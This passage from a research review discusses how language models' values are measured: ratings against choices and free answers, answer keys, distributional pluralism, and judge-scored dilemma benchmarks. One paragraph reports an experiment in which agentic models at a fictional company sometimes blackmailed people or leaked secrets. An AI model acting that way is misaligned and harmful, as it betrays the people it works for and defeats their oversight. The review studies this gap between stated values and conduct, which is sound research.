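Chetvergov and colleagues compared ratings, choices and free answers on the same situations. Models chose the response they had rated higher about 73% of the time, with ties counted as half. The team also ranked ten values by how strongly each kind of answer favoured them. The median correlation between the rankings was 0.73 for ratings and choices, 0.50 for choices and free answers, and 0.43 for ratings and free answers. In one situation, GLM-4.7 gave its highest rating to a response about support and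 financial advice, consistently chose a different response in the paired comparisons, and wrote a free answer about legal options and safety. The main scoring method found no values in 47% of the free answers, which probably explains some of their lower correlation with the other two.

Other comparisons with free text have similar weaknesses. Nair and Wang (2026), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, compared models' short decisions on everyday dilemmas with longer answers that listed arguments in order of importance. The values behind the short decisions correlated only weakly with those behind the longer answers. But the values behind longer answers with different numbers of arguments also correlated only weakly with each other, so no short answer could have predicted all of them well.

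Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, asked four models which of ten values they would encourage when advising somebody, then had them write the advice. Agreement between the models' answers and their advice was 0.44 to 0.48, where 1 is perfect and random labels score about 0.30. Reasoning before writing the advice lowered agreement for three of the four models. But the measure treats a value that the advice doesn't mention as neutral, and short advice can hardly cover ten values, so some of the gap may just be due to brevity.

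The gap may be most serious when a model acts on its own. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which models could send emails and read sensitive information at a fictional company. Models from every developer in the experiment sometimes resorted to blackmail or leaked secrets, although such models do well on ordinary tests of judgement. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) proposes measuring this "judgment-action gap" by comparing what a model judges right for somebody else with what it does as an agent in the same scenario.

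Some of the differences between models' stated values and their choices are systematic. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) compared ten models' answers to an abstract questionnaire with their choices in concrete conflicts. Across ten values, an average of 7.8 models shifted in the same direction. If each model were equally likely to shift either way, the average would be about 6.2. Researchers might be able to correct for a shift that most models share.

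They can also improve predictions by separating strong preferences from weak ones. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) ranked 16 values by asking models which of two mattered more, and compared this ranking with one from the models' choices in 3,000 dilemmas. When both tests forced a choice, the correlation for Llama 3.1 405B was about 0.2. The correlation rose to about 0.7 when the team let models answer "equal" or "depends" in the abstract comparisons and dropped those answers. Forced hard labels conceal the strength of a preference, which seems to help predict choices.

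When models could also decline to choose in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models, because so few choices remained. The dilemmas were also multiple-choice questions, so even the correlation of 0.7 is between two kinds of test.

Most of these studies used greedy decoding, so they provide little evidence on whether soft labels would predict conduct better. Shen, Singh and colleagues found correlations of mostly 0.1 to 0.3 between probabilities and ratings of actions, which is not encouraging. Changing the options may be a more promising approach. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) measures the probabilities that models give to plausible replies to real users' queries. This is still a soft label over a fixed list, but the list contains replies that a user might actually read.

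### Some questions have a right answer

1. On some items, nearly everyone agrees which option is right.
2. The few people who answer differently are mistaken or careless, and a model has no reason to copy them.
3. A model should therefore choose the agreed option, and accuracy measures how often it does.

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, count an answer as correct if it can be verified conclusively or if the overwhelming majority of people across various backgrounds would agree with it. The answer to the pedestrian item easily meets this standard. For this item, an answer key is better than a human response distribution. If 3% of respondents chose "accelerate" by mistake or as a joke, a model that matched the distribution perfectly would recommend hitting the pedestrian 3% of the time.

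However, a hard score can be inadequate even when the key is fair. Suppose a model gives "accelerate" a probability of 10%. Greedy decoding always produces "slow down", so the model's accuracy on the item is 1, the same as if the probability were 0.01%. But if the model samples its answers and 20 people ask, there is an 88% chance that at least one gets "accelerate".

The 10% can also be an artefact of the test. Scherrer and colleagues counted a question form without valid answers as an even split, so a model that always chooses to wait in five of the six question forms and gives no valid answer to the sixth would get 8% for hitting the pedestrian without ever choosing it. They also suspected that some small models were inconsistent because their training included more "A or B" questions than yes-or-no comparisons. A hard label would hide such artefacts along with the real danger, so it's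 better to look at the replies behind the 10%.

Even soft scores can obscure how often a model fails. Take two invented models and 100 items with agreed answers and two options each:

| | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the wrong option | 10% on every item | 100% on ten items, 0 on the rest |
| Expected wrong answers when sampling each item once | 10 | 10 |
| Accuracy of the top option | 100% | 90% |
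| Average Brier score (lower is better) | 0.02 | 0.20 |

Both models give the wrong answer equally often, and the average probability on the keyed option is 0.9 for both, but accuracy and the Brier score favour Model P. Average probability is not a proper score, but that matters little when the researcher wants to measure how often a model gives bad answers and uses the same temperature as the product. The models still fail differently, because Model Q's failures are predictable and Model P's could occur on any item.

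The claim that people agree also needs checking. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, took 30 questions from each of nine tests with answer keys and gave each of 117 people some of them. On average, people's answers matched the keys 69.7% of the time. The figure was 88% for simple ethical questions and 72% for moral permissibility. One key labelled the remark "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" unsupportive, but people rated its supportiveness 69 out of 100 on average. Researchers should check whether people accept an answer key before using it.

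### Where people divide

1. On many questions, reasonable people disagree and nothing settles the matter.
2. A model that always takes one side gives that side more weight than it has among people.
3. A model whose answers divide as people's do gives each side weight in proportion to its support.

The reference should then be the human response distribution, which only a soft label can match on a divided item.

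Sorensen and colleagues call this goal distributional pluralism. A model achieves it if, for any prompt, it is as likely to give each response as the people it is meant to represent. They object to fitting models to an average preference because this treats differences between people as noise. Ying and colleagues also recommend population distributions for subjective questions, but their goal is to test whether a machine is human-like. Their target therefore includes human mistakes, which a developer may not want a model to make.

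The study also had each person give graded judgements on a slider from 0 to 100 and report their confidence separately. People were often confident in intermediate ratings, so a pluralist who uses forced choices as the reference could misjudge a model. If everyone thinks an action is 60% acceptable, a forced choice could record unanimous approval. A model with a 60/40 split would then seem far from public opinion, even though its split matches every respondent's rating.

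One objection to distributional pluralism is that a popular view may be wrong. Sorensen and colleagues accept that a model matching a population would repeat harmful opinions as often as people hold them, and they suggest restricting the model to reasonable answers. In the example of the colleague who leaves early, excluding the lie would change the reference distribution from (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) to about (0.56, 0.44, 0). But somebody then has to decide which answers are reasonable, much as somebody has to write an answer key.

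It is also unclear whose views a model should match. Sorensen and colleagues ask who the target population would be for a general system like ChatGPT. Respondents to a survey or visitors to a forum may not represent the model's users, and even a good match to an overall population can hide large errors. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, give an example in which 80% of one group and 20% of another, equally large group choose A. A model that swaps the two groups' figures still matches the overall 50/50 split exactly. Reporting each group separately would reveal the error, but each group has fewer respondents than the whole population, so its distribution is noisier. Of the 70 works Wu and Bodhwani reviewed, only 29 met their requirement of specifying both a form of pluralism and the people whose answers define success.

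The hardest objection to answer seems to be that an adviser has a different task from a pollster. If you ask a friend what to tell the manager, you don't want the friend to pick an answer at random, weighted by public opinion. If a model's answers matched the distribution perfectly, half of users would be told to send the manager to the colleague, 40% to report the colleague's absences and 10% to lie, and none of them would learn that people disagree.

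For advice, Sorensen and colleagues recommend Overton pluralism, in which a model presents all the reasonable answers. A pluralist could argue that a model advises far more people than any friend, so constant one-sided advice could shift opinion across a society. That is a good argument against one-sided advice, but an answer that explains both sides avoids the problem for each user, not just on average. A multiple-choice test can't credit a model for such an answer, because the model hasn't chosen an option.

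Distributional pluralism is much more convincing when a model is used to stand in for a population, as when researchers test a survey on it before giving the survey to people. Sorensen and colleagues propose it mainly for such uses. Russo and colleagues' results suggest that models would need a lot of help to represent a population on divisive dilemmas.

### Answers outside the list

Both labels rest on the assumption that the options include what the model would say. Chetvergov and colleagues tested this by asking models to choose between their own earlier free answer and each listed option, in both orders. They scored 1 if the model chose its own answer both times, −1 if it chose the listed option both times, and 0 if its choice changed with the order. The median score across the 17 configurations that met the study's criteria was 0.79. This suggests that a forced choice often records a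 second-best answer, although models may partly prefer the style of their own text.

*D2VBench* (Hao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) contains 10,000 everyday dilemmas in Chinese, each with four possible courses of action. The tested model answers freely without seeing these options, and a judge model then selects every option consistent with the answer. In one dilemma about a flooded road, a model recommended taking a detour, calling for help and stopping briefly somewhere safe, which matched two of the options. A hard label would have kept only one of them, and a soft label of (0.5, 0.5) would have suggested that the model was undecided between two plans when it had proposed combining them.

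Between 0.47% and 1.54% of replies matched no option, depending on the tested model. In 62 of the 100 such replies that the team read, the model turned to official channels such as the police or the courts. The other 38 offered moral principles without a usable plan. In an ordinary multiple-choice test, these models would have had to choose a listed option.

Matching is only the first step in the scoring. Each option comes with about 13 points that a good justification might mention, such as consequences, risks and practical obstacles. If *c*ᵢ is the percentage of option *i*'s points that the reply covers, the score is:

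score = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ*c*ᵢ / Σᵢ *w*ᵢ, summed over the matched options

The weight *w*ᵢ is 1.5 for the option that annotators considered closest to universal values and 1 for the others. A reply that covers 60% of the favoured option's points and 40% of another's therefore scores (90 + 40)/2.5 = 52.

When a reply matches only one option, the weight cancels out. A reply that covers 60% of the points for the worst option scores 60, the same as one that covers 60% of the points for the best. The score therefore mainly measures how thoroughly a model justifies its plan, and much less which plan it chooses. The prompt also tells models to discuss the five kinds of consideration the judge looks for, so their answers are not entirely free. A researcher interested in values would do better to report how often replies match each option, which the judge's output already contains.

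Judge models also make errors. Hao and colleagues considered five candidates and rejected three. Doubao-seed-1.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2 overlooked points in the replies, while GPT-5.1 credited points that were not there. Scores from the two they kept, GLM-4.6 and Qwen3-Max, correlated with human scores at 0.74 to 0.86 across the five kinds of consideration. These figures cover only the points in replies from a single model and do not measure how often a judge matches a reply to the wrong option.

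The two judges ranked the eight tested models in the same overall order when each reply could match several options, but not when it could match only one. Even with several options allowed, they disagreed on some close comparisons within categories. On questions about survival and security, GLM-4.6 scored its own replies above DeepSeek-R1's, while Qwen3-Max scored DeepSeek-R1's higher.

The criteria can matter as much as the judge. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, re-examined a test that scores models' free-form moral analyses against criteria written by philosophers. They found that 44% of these criteria broke the test's own rule about generality. Rewriting those criteria raised the models' scores by an average of 18.4 points, with no change to the models' answers. When models were asked to write lists of criteria, the lists covered more of the philosophers' considerations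 than the models' analyses had, so a consideration missing from a free-form answer is weak evidence that the model cannot identify it.

Misreadings distort results most when the model rarely makes errors. If a judge misreads one reply in ten, a model that always waits for the pedestrian will appear to hit him 10% of the time, and collecting more replies won't correct this. But on items with an agreed answer, apparent failures should be few enough for a person to read them all.
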